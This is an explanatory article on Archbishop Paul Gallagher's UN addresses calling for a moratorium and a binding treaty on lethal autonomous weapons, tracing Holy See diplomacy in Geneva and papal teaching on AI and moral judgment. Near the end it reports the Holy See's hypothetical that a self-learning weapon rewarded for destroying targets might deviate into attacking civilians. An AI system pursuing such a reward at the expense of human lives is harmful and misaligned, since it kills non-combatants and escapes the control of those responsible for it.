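# Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher's UN addresses on AI governance and autonomous weapons

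## Gallagher, the Holy See and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher is in effect the foreign minister of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. In speeches to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council in 2023 and 2025, he discussed artificial intelligence and lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. He asked governments for a pause on these weapons and for binding rules. Holy See diplomats had made much the same case since 2013 in Geneva, where states discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty.

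### Gallagher's office and the Holy See's vote

Gallagher, born in Liverpool in 1954, joined the Holy See's diplomatic service in 1984 and served as papal ambassador in Burundi, Guatemala and Australia. Pope Francis made him Secretary for Relations with States on 8 November 2014. He was the first native English speaker in the post (Vatican Radio, 2014). He ranks below the Cardinal Secretary of State and runs the section of the Vatican's Secretariat of State that deals with civil governments and international organisations. He still holds the office under Pope Leo XIV. In September 2026 he spoke for the Holy See at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, according to Catholic Culture's *Archbishop Gallagher calls for nuclear nonproliferation*. Catholic World News' *Archbishop Gallagher urges nations to rediscover courage to negotiate* (2026) reports that he addressed European security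 ministers that December.

The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the UN since 6 April 1964. The Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* reproduces the General Assembly resolution of July 2004 that lists its rights as an observer. The Holy See may speak in the general debate, reply to other speakers, circulate documents and co-sponsor drafts that refer to it. It may not vote in the Assembly or put forward candidates. However, according to a note by the Secretary-General (United Nations, 2004), it votes like any other participant at conferences that the Assembly convenes and opens to "all States", which matters for any weapons treaty.

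The Holy See has higher standing in the CCW. It is a party to the convention and to its protocols on landmines and explosive remnants of war, according to The Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2019), a country profile by researchers who track landmine policy. Its ambassador could therefore speak of what "we, as States parties" ought to do in a December 2016 speech to a CCW conference, which Vatican Radio (2016) printed. CCW parties decide by consensus, so the Holy See formally has as much say as the United States or Russia, though it has no military power.

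### Two drones and five terms

The pilot of a remotely controlled armed drone might watch a truck on a road through the drone's camera, conclude that it carries fighters and fire. With an autonomous drone, the crew instead loads a target profile, such as the outline and heat signature of a military truck, and launches the drone over several square kilometres of countryside. When the software finds a match, the drone attacks a truck that the crew never saw and may not have known was there.

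Drones that search for targets by profile count as LAWS, but drones under remote human control do not. The USCCB, the conference of US Catholic bishops, makes the same distinction. The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official* reported that Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, the Holy See's ambassador in Geneva, used a similar Red Cross definition in November 2018. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The same article points out that the landmine was the first autonomous weapon under this broad definition. States still had no universally agreed definition in 2024, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*.

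International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military gain. The pilot makes both judgments while looking at the truck, but the crew of the hunting drone has to make them in advance, without knowing which truck the drone will find or who will be standing beside it.

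Meaningful human control requires a person to understand, direct and answer for a use of force. Formal approval is not enough. If the hunting drone sent each match to an operator who had two seconds to press a button and no other information, a human would be "in the loop" but would have little control.

A moratorium on LAWS is an agreed pause in developing or using them while governments work out rules. A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, unlike a declaration or a set of guidelines. Someone who asks for both wants states to keep LAWS such as hunting drones out of service now, and later to set out in enforceable rules which of them are permanently unlawful.

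### Geneva by consensus, New York by vote

The CCW is a framework treaty whose protocols each cover a kind of weapon, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A CCW ban on LAWS would most likely be a new protocol.

Reaching one is a slow process. CCW parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a larger review conference. At these meetings they give a group of experts a mandate, the group talks and reports back, and the parties decide whether to renew or strengthen the mandate. In 2013 they adopted the first mandate on LAWS, which allowed only informal expert meetings. These took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, whose members are government delegations, not independent specialists. It held its first session in November 2017, and the Holy See spoke on the opening day, according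 to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017).

The parties can move from mandated talks to negotiating a treaty only by consensus, meaning that no state objects. In December 2021, just before the Sixth Review Conference, the expert group failed to agree on a way forward. Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, attributed the slow progress to resistance from a few countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, although a majority of states wanted legal limits. The consensus rule keeps military powers in the talks because nobody can outvote them, and a protocol they had accepted would bind the armies most likely to field such weapons. But the rule also allows any of these powers to stall the talks for years.

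The General Assembly in New York decides by vote and can convene a treaty conference over the objections of a minority, as it did for nuclear weapons. The Holy See had no vote on the resolution that opened those negotiations, but it took part in them in 2017, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Holy See*. Gallagher signed the resulting treaty that year, and a photograph of him doing so appears on *Holy See*, a page by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. He therefore knew the Assembly route at first hand before he spoke there about LAWS. He also knew its weakness, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

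### What the Holy See had asked for before 2023

The Holy See's first statement on autonomous weapons was mostly about remotely piloted drones. On 14 November 2013 its permanent observer in Geneva, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, backed the proposal for a CCW mandate on LAWS and then discussed the drones already in use. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) worried that low risk to one's own side makes it easier to start a war, and that distance and automation make it harder to tell who is to blame when a strike goes wrong. He wanted the people who decide on strikes to have training, good information and enough time to think, and he doubted that drone operators always did. The Holy See therefore did not consider a pilot's presence at the screen sufficient, and its later insistence that human control be more than nominal grew from this position.

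Six months later, on 13 May 2014, Tomasi told the first informal expert meeting that machines cannot replace humans in decisions over life and death. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) gives his speech in full. Some of his objections concerned consequences. He warned that nobody could properly answer for a machine's crimes, that other states would copy the technology, and that leaders who risk no casualties would go to war more lightly. Better engineering or better law might in principle weaken these objections. But Tomasi also said that software able to comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because a human being would still be missing from the decision to kill, an objection that no test result could answer. He also cited the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting before the weapons spread.

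That November, five days after Gallagher's appointment, Tomasi asked the CCW parties to renew the mandate. In *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, Tomasi (2014) also said the issue went beyond the scope of the CCW, which deals mainly with humanitarian law. The remark was an early hint that Geneva might not be the only place to raise the issue.

The fullest statement of the moral case is a paper that the Holy See's Geneva mission submitted in April 2015. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi (2021) reprint it with other early documents in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. The mission centered its case on prudence as Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas understood it, the ability, learned from experience, to apply a general rule to a particular case. A judge must sometimes break the letter of a law to save its spirit, and the mission asked how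 anyone could program a system to break its own rules. In Catholic ethics, an act with both good and bad effects is permissible only if the agent intends the good ones, and the mission saw no way to connect such intention to anything in the robotics of the time.

The mission also addressed the objection that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage or revenge and machines would not. It answered that a well-trained officer with a sense of human values can restrain the barbarity of war. It called this "demonstrable", but the paper contains no demonstration. Whether soldiers or machines would kill more civilians is an empirical question, and the mission's answer to it is much weaker than its argument that a person should make the decision either way.

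According to Tomasi's speech of April 2015, published by Vatican Radio (2015), the Holy See wanted to ban the combination of lethal capacity with a possible loss of effective human control, rather than autonomy itself. The mission's paper of the same month describes an autonomous weapon as one capable of "innovating", that is, of behaving in ways its user has neither foreseen nor prescribed. By that description, a drone with a fixed target profile might not count as autonomous, since its crew prescribed what it would do. It could still fall under the ban if the crew might lose control of it.

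A working paper of 7 April 2016 put the line elsewhere. Here an autonomous weapon is one that can identify a target, select it and trigger action on it without human supervision, which plainly takes in the hunting drone. The mission then gave three conditions under which human control of a partly autonomous robot could be "significant":

- a human supervisor can switch off the autonomous mode at any time;
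- the robot works in an area whose boundaries, contents and likely events people know in full;
- people know the whole range of things the robot might do.

The hunting drone meets the condition on supervision if its crew can recall it, and it may meet the condition on behaviour if its software does not learn or rewrite itself. It fails the condition on surroundings over open countryside, because the crew cannot know who will drive down the road that afternoon, and it fails badly over a city. Hardly any battlefield is known in the way the paper requires. Applied strictly to armed systems, the conditions therefore come close to a general prohibition, even though they read like criteria for acceptable autonomy. They are still more concrete than most of what the Holy See has said since, because an engineer or a lawyer could check a weapon against them.

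Jurkovič, who had succeeded Tomasi, presented the paper on 11 April 2016 and asked the CCW parties to prohibit LAWS outright, as they had other weapons. Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer* (2016) reproduces the speech, in which he said that bans on landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons mostly came after great suffering and that this time states could act first. At the review conference in December he called the proposed Group of Governmental Experts "the least that the CCW can do" and repeated that prevention and prohibition were the best option. In March 2019 he asked the group how autonomous weapons could respond to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", as CatholicPhilly's *Autonomous weapons systems threaten peace, says Vatican official* (2019) reported. Those words come from the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war meant to protect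 people where no specific rule applies, which suits his argument because no treaty yet mentions autonomous weapons.

In August 2021 the mission raised a more definite worry about the technology when it warned the expert group about swarms of small attack drones in cities. National Catholic Register's *Vatican* quotes the mission's reasoning that such systems could misidentify targets because they had learned from limited data, and that the random element in a swarm's behaviour makes indiscriminate harm more likely. This is a technical objection that better data might partly meet, and it adds to the older claim that no machine should decide at all.

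The Holy See had completed the position Gallagher would take to New York by 15 December 2021. At the Sixth Review Conference, Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the Geneva mission, called for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision over weapon systems". According to Zengarini, he said that adequate supervision keeps the use of a weapon within ethics and humanitarian law. Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the reference point for research, development and use, even where no specific rule exists. Supervision is consistent if the weapon can never contradict the main purpose that the human authority has set for it. The consistency requirement is the closest of the three to the 2016 tests, and the other two are harder to apply to an actual drone.

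Putzer asked for negotiations on a binding instrument and a moratorium on developing and using LAWS in the meantime. He also proposed an international organisation for AI that would let all states take part in "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. The phrase closely follows Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he may have had the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind as a model. However, he described a body that would share knowledge, and gave it no role in inspecting weapons.

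In 2023 Gallagher's colleague Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu told the UN in Geneva that armed conflicts were turning into "playgrounds" for testing ever more sophisticated weapons, and gave kamikaze and swarm drones as examples. *The Church’s call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, quotes his remarks. When Gallagher raised lethal autonomous weapons at the General Assembly that September, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had been discussing them for almost ten years but had not begun negotiating a treaty.

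## What Gallagher told the UN, speech by speech

Gallagher brought the Geneva demands to the UN General Assembly in New York on 26 September 2023. He spoke in the General Debate, where states and observers set out their concerns each year. The Vatican published the text as *Statement by His Excellency Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher* (2023). It runs from the war in Ukraine to religious persecution, with five paragraphs on AI between the passages on nuclear weapons and climate change.

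He began by quoting Pope Francis's statement that it is unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm, and added that this held for LAWS too. The principle would apply equally to software that rejects asylum claims. He also pointed out that when a decision is part human and part automatic, it becomes harder to foresee its effects and to tell who or what contributed which part. With a weapon, that makes it harder to say who should answer for a wrongful strike.

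Gallagher then asked states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument governing LAWS and to observe a moratorium until the negotiations ended. He said human oversight of weapon systems had to be "adequate, meaningful and consistent", almost the same wording Putzer had used in Geneva in 2021, because only human beings can judge the ethical impact of their actions and the responsibilities that follow. The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) described the proposal as a pause long enough to negotiate an agreement, and noted that several other speakers had raised concerns about AI.

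A treaty "governing" LAWS could ban the hunting drone outright or allow it under conditions, such as only at sea. Gallagher also said that the use of LAWS should comply with international humanitarian law, which suggests that some uses could. But if no algorithm may decide about a person's life, complying with the law is not enough. Jurkovič had already asked for an outright ban in 2016. Gallagher did not resolve this, though he may have meant that humanitarian law is the minimum that already binds every army and that the treaty would add to it.

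Gallagher left out much of what a negotiator would need. He did not define LAWS, choose between Geneva and New York as the venue, or set a deadline. Putzer had asked for a moratorium on development and use, but Gallagher asked only for one "on them". The missing deadline matters because the moratorium was to last as long as the negotiations, which had not begun.

### An international organisation for AI

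In the same speech Gallagher supported the creation of an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence. It would help states exchange scientific and technological information as fully as possible, for peaceful uses, the common good and "integral human development", a Catholic term for the development of the whole person and of every people. Putzer had proposed such a body in nearly the same words. Gallagher did not go into this detail, but it might give a country with no AI industry access to research and hospital software.

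The AI organisation Gallagher proposed in 2023 invites comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose work he described in Vienna in September 2024. That address does not mention AI, but it suggests what he valued in an international technical body (Holy See, 2024). He praised the agency's inspectors at the Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant in Ukraine and called its safeguards, the checks that stop states from diverting nuclear material to weapons, essential to peace. He also praised its programmes to bring radiotherapy to cancer patients in developing countries and to improve food security. His AI organisation would spread benefits in a similar way but, like Putzer, he gave it no power to inspect.

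This gap is serious for weapons. A program that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs can help a city plan its roads or help the hunting drone find trucks. Software is easy to copy and hard to track, unlike uranium, which nuclear inspectors can measure. An organisation that only promoted exchange might therefore help spread the means of building autonomous weapons. The treaty and the moratorium would have to prevent that, but Gallagher did not say who would enforce them.

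Gallagher's support for a new institution also fits poorly with his earlier statement in the same speech that UN reform should not begin by multiplying meetings, structures or institutions, and should make the existing ones work better. Perhaps he thought that no existing body could do the job, but he did not argue the point. None of his three New York texts of September 2025 on AI mentions the proposed organisation.

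### Geneva, February 2025

On 26 February 2025 Gallagher addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of 65 states that is separate from the CCW but also works by consensus. He complained that a long stalemate had held the conference "hostage" and that it still had no proper mandate to negotiate (Lubov, 2025, *Archbishop Gallagher*).

On military technology, Gallagher first said that remote control had dulled people's sense of the devastation weapons cause and of their own responsibility for using them. Tomasi had said something similar about drones in 2013. A rule requiring human control would not prevent this detachment, because a drone pilot is in control and may still feel detached. Gallagher found LAWS ethically troubling for a separate reason, which was that no machine has what he called the "unique human capacity for moral judgment".

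Lubov reports no call for a treaty or a moratorium, though a short news report could easily have left one out.

### The Security Council, 25 September 2025

Gallagher gave his fullest statement on military AI seven months later, at a Security Council open debate on AI and international peace and security. South Korea had convened the debate, in which states outside the Council could speak. The text from the Holy See (2025) is barely a page long, but all of it concerns AI. He began with the benefits, saying AI could help the UN pursue development, peace and human rights. He then called the danger urgent because AI was rapidly entering both conventional and nuclear weapon systems.

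He asked for "an immediate moratorium on the development or use of LAWS" and for a legally binding instrument to keep decisions over life and death under "meaningful human control". This is more specific than his 2023 request. The moratorium would start at once and cover testing the hunting drone as well as launching it, and he did not say that it should end when negotiations ended. But he did not mention production, sale or stockpiling, all of which the treaty banning anti-personnel mines covers. Read literally, his moratorium would let a government buy finished hunting drones and store them. He can hardly have intended that, but whoever drafted the moratorium would have to prohibit it explicitly.

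Gallagher said that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) raise legal, security, humanitarian and ethical concerns because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment. He had used the same wording about moral judgment in Geneva, and a footnote cites *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 Vatican note on AI, as its source. The lack of moral judgment supports the ethical concern much better than the other three. How well a machine would follow the laws of war is an empirical question, and its lack of moral judgment does not explain why it would make the world less secure.

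Gallagher also warned of a new arms race in which states build AI into military systems, including space assets and missile defence. He said that the possibility of miscalculation created unprecedented uncertainty, but did not explain how a miscalculation would happen. One possibility is that missile-defence software, with only a few minutes to classify a launch, mistakes a harmless rocket for an incoming missile, and commanders who trust the software respond to an attack that never took place.

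He was most worried about nuclear command and control, the people and systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide how to respond and send the order. He said that using AI there introduces "new unknown risks" far beyond those of nuclear deterrence, which he already considered fragile and morally troubling. He gave no example, so it is hard to judge how large he thought these risks were. A year later Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, the Holy See's observer at the UN in New York, was more definite. He said that AI shortens the time for decisions and adds new sources of error, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*.

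Gallagher made no separate demand about nuclear command, such as asking the nuclear powers to promise that a human being would always decide on a launch. He did not explain why, but the reason may be that the Holy See wants them to give up nuclear weapons altogether, and such a promise might seem to accept that they can keep them.

At the end he asked the Council to recognise that some applications of technology, such as those that replace human judgment in matters of life and death, cross "inviolable boundaries that must never ...". This was the closest Gallagher came to demanding a permanent ban, because an inviolable boundary is permanent and absolute, whereas a moratorium is temporary and a treaty can contain exceptions. But he did not use the word "prohibit", and he asked the Council only to recognise the boundary and pay close attention to scientific progress. He did not request a resolution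 binding on all UN members, which the Council has the power to adopt but which the United States or Russia could have vetoed.

### Four days, three speeches

The next day, 26 September, Gallagher spoke at a UN meeting on nuclear disarmament. In the Holy See's text (2025), he mentioned AI in one sentence, repeating his concern about an arms race involving space assets and missile defence. He did not mention LAWS or, more surprisingly given the meeting's subject, AI in nuclear command. All his specific requests were about nuclear arms control, such as starting talks on fissile material and bringing more states into existing treaties. Capelli (2025), in *Holy See says arms race 'unacceptable' and risks 'nuclear catastrophe'*, reports that he also addressed a conference on the nuclear test-ban treaty that day.

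On 29 September he returned to the General Debate. The main themes of the written text (Holy See, 2025) are peace, justice and truth. The discussion of disarmament, under peace, gives figures for military spending and nuclear warheads but does not mention AI. AI comes up under justice, between migration and workers' rights.

Here Gallagher spoke mostly about dignity and work. He said that AI put many people at risk of losing their jobs, and that work is a vocation as well as a living. He warned against the "technocratic paradigm", the view that technology alone can solve all the world's problems, because it often puts efficiency above human dignity. He also said that AI makes choices autonomously and produces results its programmers did not foresee, and that this raised fundamental questions about ethics and safety. He did not bring up LAWS at that point, though the Holy See's Geneva mission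 had described an autonomous weapon in much the same terms in 2015.

In his remarks on humanitarian law, Gallagher said that military personnel remain fully responsible for violations and cannot excuse them by pointing to a superior's orders. He did not discuss the related question of who is responsible when software has picked the target.

Gallagher called for "clear ethical guidelines and regulatory frameworks for AI" that would protect human dignity, transparency, accountability and inclusion. Guidelines are not normally binding, and a regulatory framework could be a national law or an international agreement. He did not say which he had in mind, who should write the rules, or whether they should apply to armies. He made no demand about lethal autonomous weapons systems in this speech.

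Gallagher may not have read the full text aloud. It would take well over half an hour to deliver, and the Assembly asks speakers to keep to 15 minutes. The UN's summary of the speech includes a remark about "technological disruption" but doesn't mention AI or LAWS. The summary is too brief to show whether he delivered the AI passage.

This text does not mention LAWS, but that is weak evidence that the Holy See had lost interest in a moratorium. Gallagher had asked for one four days earlier, in a debate on AI and security. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that the Holy See, represented by Monsignor Daniel Pacho, renewed the call at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026.

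### Vienna, September 2026

Gallagher spoke about AI again on 15 September 2026, at the IAEA's General Conference. He said states should use it in the nuclear field only if they take account of the risks and follow sound safety standards, as Kathpress' *Vatikan pocht auf verantwortungsvollen Umgang mit Atomtechnologie* reported. He wanted ethics, human control and the common good to guide innovation, according to Valledaostaglocal.it's *Le Saint-Siège appelle à une gouvernance éthique du nucléaire* (2026).

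Much of the speech was about civilian technology. The Catholic Herald's *Archbishop Gallagher marks 40 years since Chernobyl with call for nuclear disarmament* quotes him on the benefits of nuclear energy and the need to protect nuclear facilities in wartime. He therefore seems to have accepted AI in, say, a power station, provided that its operators manage the risks. A year earlier, speaking about nuclear command, he named no conditions under which AI would be acceptable. The two positions are compatible, since errors in a power station and in a launch decision have very different consequences.

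Gallagher did not speak in that month's General Debate in New York. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, gave the Holy See's address and called for limits on AI (Orendain, 2026, *Vatican's top diplomat pushes 2-state solution, 'limits' on AI*).

### Constant demands and changing words

In two of his New York speeches, to the General Assembly in 2023 and to the Security Council in 2025, Gallagher called for a binding instrument and a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). He argued both times that only human beings can make moral judgments.

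The wording of these demands changed, but the changes do not establish a new policy. "Governing" is broad enough to cover a ban, and in 2025 Gallagher used neither "governing" nor "prohibiting". "Oversight" can sound weaker than "control", since a crew that watches the hunting drone and can recall it oversees the drone without choosing its target. But Putzer had explained the earlier formula in demanding terms, and in 2016 the Geneva mission had treated supervision as one condition of significant human control. Gallagher may have meant the same thing by "oversight" and "control". He also never withdrew the proposal for an international AI organisation, and the general frameworks he asked for in 2025 could exist alongside such an organisation.

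| | General Assembly, 26 September 2023 | Security Council, 25 September 2025 | General Assembly, 29 September 2025 (written text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding instrument on LAWS | Yes, "governing" them | Yes, to keep life-and-death decisions under human control | No request |
| Moratorium on LAWS | Until negotiations end | Immediate, on development or use | No request |
| Human role | "Adequate, meaningful and consistent" oversight of weapons | "Meaningful human control" | AI must not supplant human moral judgment |
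| Institutions and rules for AI | International Organization for Artificial Intelligence | No new institution | Ethical guidelines and regulatory frameworks |
| AI in nuclear command, missile defence and space | No warning | Warning about all three | No warning |

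## How the speeches relate to papal teaching on AI

Pope Francis published his two main texts on AI and weapons after Gallagher's General Assembly speech of 26 September 2023, so the speech could not have drawn on either. *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Pope Francis, 2023), his message for the World Day of Peace, is dated 8 December 2023, and his address to the G7 leaders followed in June 2024. Gallagher may have known that the message was coming, because the Vatican had announced its theme by 8 August (Rome Reports, 2023).

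### The papal texts behind the 2023 speech

The footnotes to Gallagher's AI passage cite two short addresses by Francis, neither of which mentions weapons. Gallagher's remark about decisions that are part human and part automatic comes from *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly of the Pontifical Academy* (Pope Francis, 2020), where Francis was discussing decisions in medicine, the economy and social life. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia read this address to the Pontifical Academy for Life on Francis's behalf on 28 February 2020. The footnote gives the year as 2023, apparently by mistake.

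The principle that no algorithm should decide about someone's life and future comes from *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (Pope Francis, 2023). The Rome Call is a statement of AI ethics whose first signatories included Microsoft and IBM. Francis gave the example of asylum seekers. When quoting Francis, Gallagher replaced the words that introduced this example with an ellipsis, then applied the principle to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

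The extension is plausible, since it would be odd to forbid software to refuse people refuge but allow it to kill them. But an asylum official can interview the applicant and study the file, whereas soldiers often fire at people they know only to be fighters. Gallagher needed a further argument about killing in war, and the quotation does not contain one.

Francis had spoken about LAWS at the UN three years earlier, on 25 September 2020. He said that they "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency" (Holy See, *To the Seventy-Fifth Session of the United Nations General Assembly*, 2020), but he did not ask for a ban, a moratorium or a treaty. This address was a much closer precedent than the two in the footnotes, but Gallagher did not cite it. Gallagher's specific requests came from the Holy See's diplomats in Geneva.

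### What Francis asked for in 2023 and 2024

In his peace message, Francis urged states to adopt a binding treaty regulating the development and use of AI "in its many forms". He wanted the treaty to encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones, and expected international organisations to help states reach and enforce agreements. Most of the uses that worried him were civilian. He mentioned software that rates mortgage applicants, predicts whether convicts will reoffend or decides on asylum claims, along with surveillance, disinformation and the loss of jobs. He also wanted poor and powerless people to have a say in the rules.

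In the message's separate section on weapons, Francis wrote that remote control had made people less aware of the devastation of war and of their own responsibility for it, a point Gallagher repeated in Geneva in February 2025. Francis called research on LAWS a cause for grave ethical concern and warned that sophisticated weapons could reach terrorists. He asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems", wording Gallagher had used in September, but did not ask for a ban or a moratorium. A treaty on AI in all its forms would presumably cover weapons, but Francis did not say so, and governments could write a general treaty that exempted their armed forces.

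Pope Francis went further six months later. In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), he told G7 leaders that it was urgent to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", starting with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control". He added: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." According to the USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), he read only part of his prepared text aloud, but the full text entered the record. Catholic News Agency reports that he made a similar call at a conference on AI ethics that July.

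The word "ultimately" suggests that Francis expected a gradual process. States would first tighten human control over their existing weapons, and the ban would then apply to weapons that still choose their own human targets. The ban would cover the hunting drone unless its crew had to approve each truck before an attack.

### Paragraph 100 of *Antiqua et Nova*

*Antiqua et nova* is a note on artificial and human intelligence by the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture. Francis approved it on 14 January 2025, and the departments issued it two weeks later. Its six paragraphs on war start from the Catholic teaching that peace is more than the absence of fighting or a balance of power, and that force alone cannot achieve it. *Antiqua et nova* accepts that AI's analytical abilities could help nations seek peace and security. But it warns that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage,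 which weakens the principle that war must be a last resort, and that these weapons could start an arms race.

Paragraph 100 describes LAWS as able to identify and strike targets "without direct human intervention". It calls them a cause for grave ethical concern because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment, and it reports that Francis had called for a prohibition on their use. It omits the word "ultimately", which he used at the G7, so the ban sounds more immediate than it did there.

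Some AI researchers fear that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. *Antiqua et nova* says this danger deserves serious attention, though it considers deliberate misuse by malicious people more pressing. It does not reject all military AI, but it calls for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" for AI in armaments and a clear stand against applications that inherently threaten human life and dignity.

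Gallagher cited paragraph 100 of *Antiqua et Nova* at the Security Council in September 2025 and followed its structure, but made different demands. *Antiqua et Nova* gives autonomous weapons' lack of moral judgment as the reason for the prohibition Francis called for. Gallagher gave the same reason for a moratorium and a binding instrument, neither of which appears in the paragraph. He added legal, security and humanitarian concerns to the ethical one without giving further reasons for them.

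The argument about moral judgment seems to have begun with the Holy See's diplomats. In 2021 its ambassador in Geneva said the human capacity for moral judgment was "more than a complex collection of algorithms" and that no one could program it into a machine, according to Catholic News Agency. Francis used nearly the same sentence in his peace message, the two departments quoted it from him, and Gallagher then cited the departments. The formula on oversight passed similarly from Putzer in 2021 to Gallagher and then to Francis in 2023. The footnote in the Security Council speech shows that the claim has the pope's approval, but it is not independent support for the claim.

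### A general treaty, a ban and a moratorium

Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in general. Gallagher did not repeat this call in any of his three New York texts of September 2025, less than two years later. He asked for binding law only on weapons, and for civilian AI he asked for guidelines and regulatory frameworks, which need not be internationally binding. He may have thought a weapons treaty more attainable, because states had already spent years discussing one. But a treaty limited to weapons would not cover software that decides on asylum claims, an example Francis gave.

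Francis's proposed ban on lethal autonomous weapons and Gallagher's proposed moratorium cover different acts. Francis wanted to prohibit the use of these weapons permanently but only to "reconsider" their development. Read literally, his ban would let a company keep designing them, though no army could ever use them. The moratorium Gallagher proposed in 2025 would stop the design work immediately, but states could later lift it.

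The two demands are compatible. States could agree on a moratorium, negotiate during it and put Francis's ban into the resulting treaty. A moratorium is also a smaller commitment for an undecided government, which can accept a pause without conceding that autonomous weapons are always wrong.

### The argument from moral judgment

Gallagher, Francis and the two Vatican departments share an argument that runs as follows:

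1. A decision to kill requires moral judgment.
2. Machines calculate but do not judge.
3. Responsibility for a killing must rest with a person.
4. Therefore a person must make the decision.

Moral judgment is necessary because general rules do not settle every case. For example, the driver of a military truck may be trying to surrender, or may have picked up a family on the road. Francis told the G7 that decisions need practical evaluation, and referred to *phronesis*, Greek for practical wisdom. The Geneva mission had relied on the same idea in its 2015 paper on prudence. But soldiers do not always exercise much judgment. Gunners who shell a map coordinate never see the people they kill, though someone has at least judged that the place is a lawful target.

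Francis distinguished choosing from deciding to explain why machines do not judge. A machine makes a "technical choice" among possibilities, using set criteria or statistical inference. The hunting drone's software, for example, might score how closely a heat signature matches its target profile and attack if the score is high enough. Human beings can also decide, which for Francis means weighing what is at stake. He nevertheless said that no machine should "choose" to take a life, which rules out even a technical choice that results in a death.

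According to *Antiqua et Nova*, better technology would not change this. A footnote says that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". No test result could therefore refute the claim, which depends on the belief that the human mind is more than the functions it performs. Many philosophers and AI researchers reject that belief. A government that also rejects it might still agree that present weapons software does not weigh moral reasons, which would be a good reason for a moratorium but a weak one for a permanent ban.

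On responsibility, the document states that "only the human person can be morally responsible". Pope Leo XIV added in a July 2025 message that responsibility for the ethical use of AI begins with those who develop, manage and oversee it, and that users share this responsibility (Catholic News Agency, *Pope Leo XIV*, 2025). Gallagher cited this message in the first footnote of his Security Council speech, but for a general remark about AI's effects.

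If Leo is right, both the makers and the crew of the hunting drone could be responsible for a wrongful strike, so people can still be to blame when an autonomous weapon kills. But as Francis warned in 2020, it can be hard to tell how much each person contributed. It may also be unfair to blame the crew for an attack on a truck that they could not have foreseen.

The conclusion leaves open which decision the person has to make. The crew of the hunting drone made a decision when they chose the profile and the area and launched it. The argument rules out the drone only with the further premise that a person must judge the particular target shortly before the attack. The Holy See came close to this premise in a statement, quoted by Catholic Review, that described the human person as irreplaceable in the "evolving context of operations". Gallagher did not state it explicitly in New York.

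### The objection that a weapon is a tool

Critics of a ban answer that a weapon is a tool. Nobody expects a torpedo to make moral judgments, and people judge its use by what the sailors intended and whom it killed. They also argue that if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, the best-known proponent of this view, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It does not act out of panic or revenge, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier can. Arkin's argument requires only that robots do better than soldiers, who also make mistakes and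 commit crimes. He opposed a pre-emptive ban but supported a moratorium until the technology met legal standards, so he could have accepted Gallagher's pause but not Francis's ban.

Francis partly accepted the comparison with tools. He told the G7 that AI was "above all else a tool", but a *sui generis* one, meaning one of its own kind. A knife stays under the control of the person holding it, whereas an AI system can adapt to its task and make choices independently of its user. This reply works well for a weapon that learns in the field, but it is weaker for a drone with a fixed target profile, which does only what its makers and crew have set it to do, although they cannot predict whom it will hit.

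The Holy See has also disputed that autonomous weapons would make civilians safer. In the statement quoted by Catholic Review, it warned that a self-learning weapon might "deviate" into attacking non-combatants to maximise efficiency. This could happen if developers rewarded the system for destroying targets and did not penalise civilian deaths heavily enough. But the Holy See gave no evidence of how often this would happen, and developers could reduce the risk by fixing the software before deployment.

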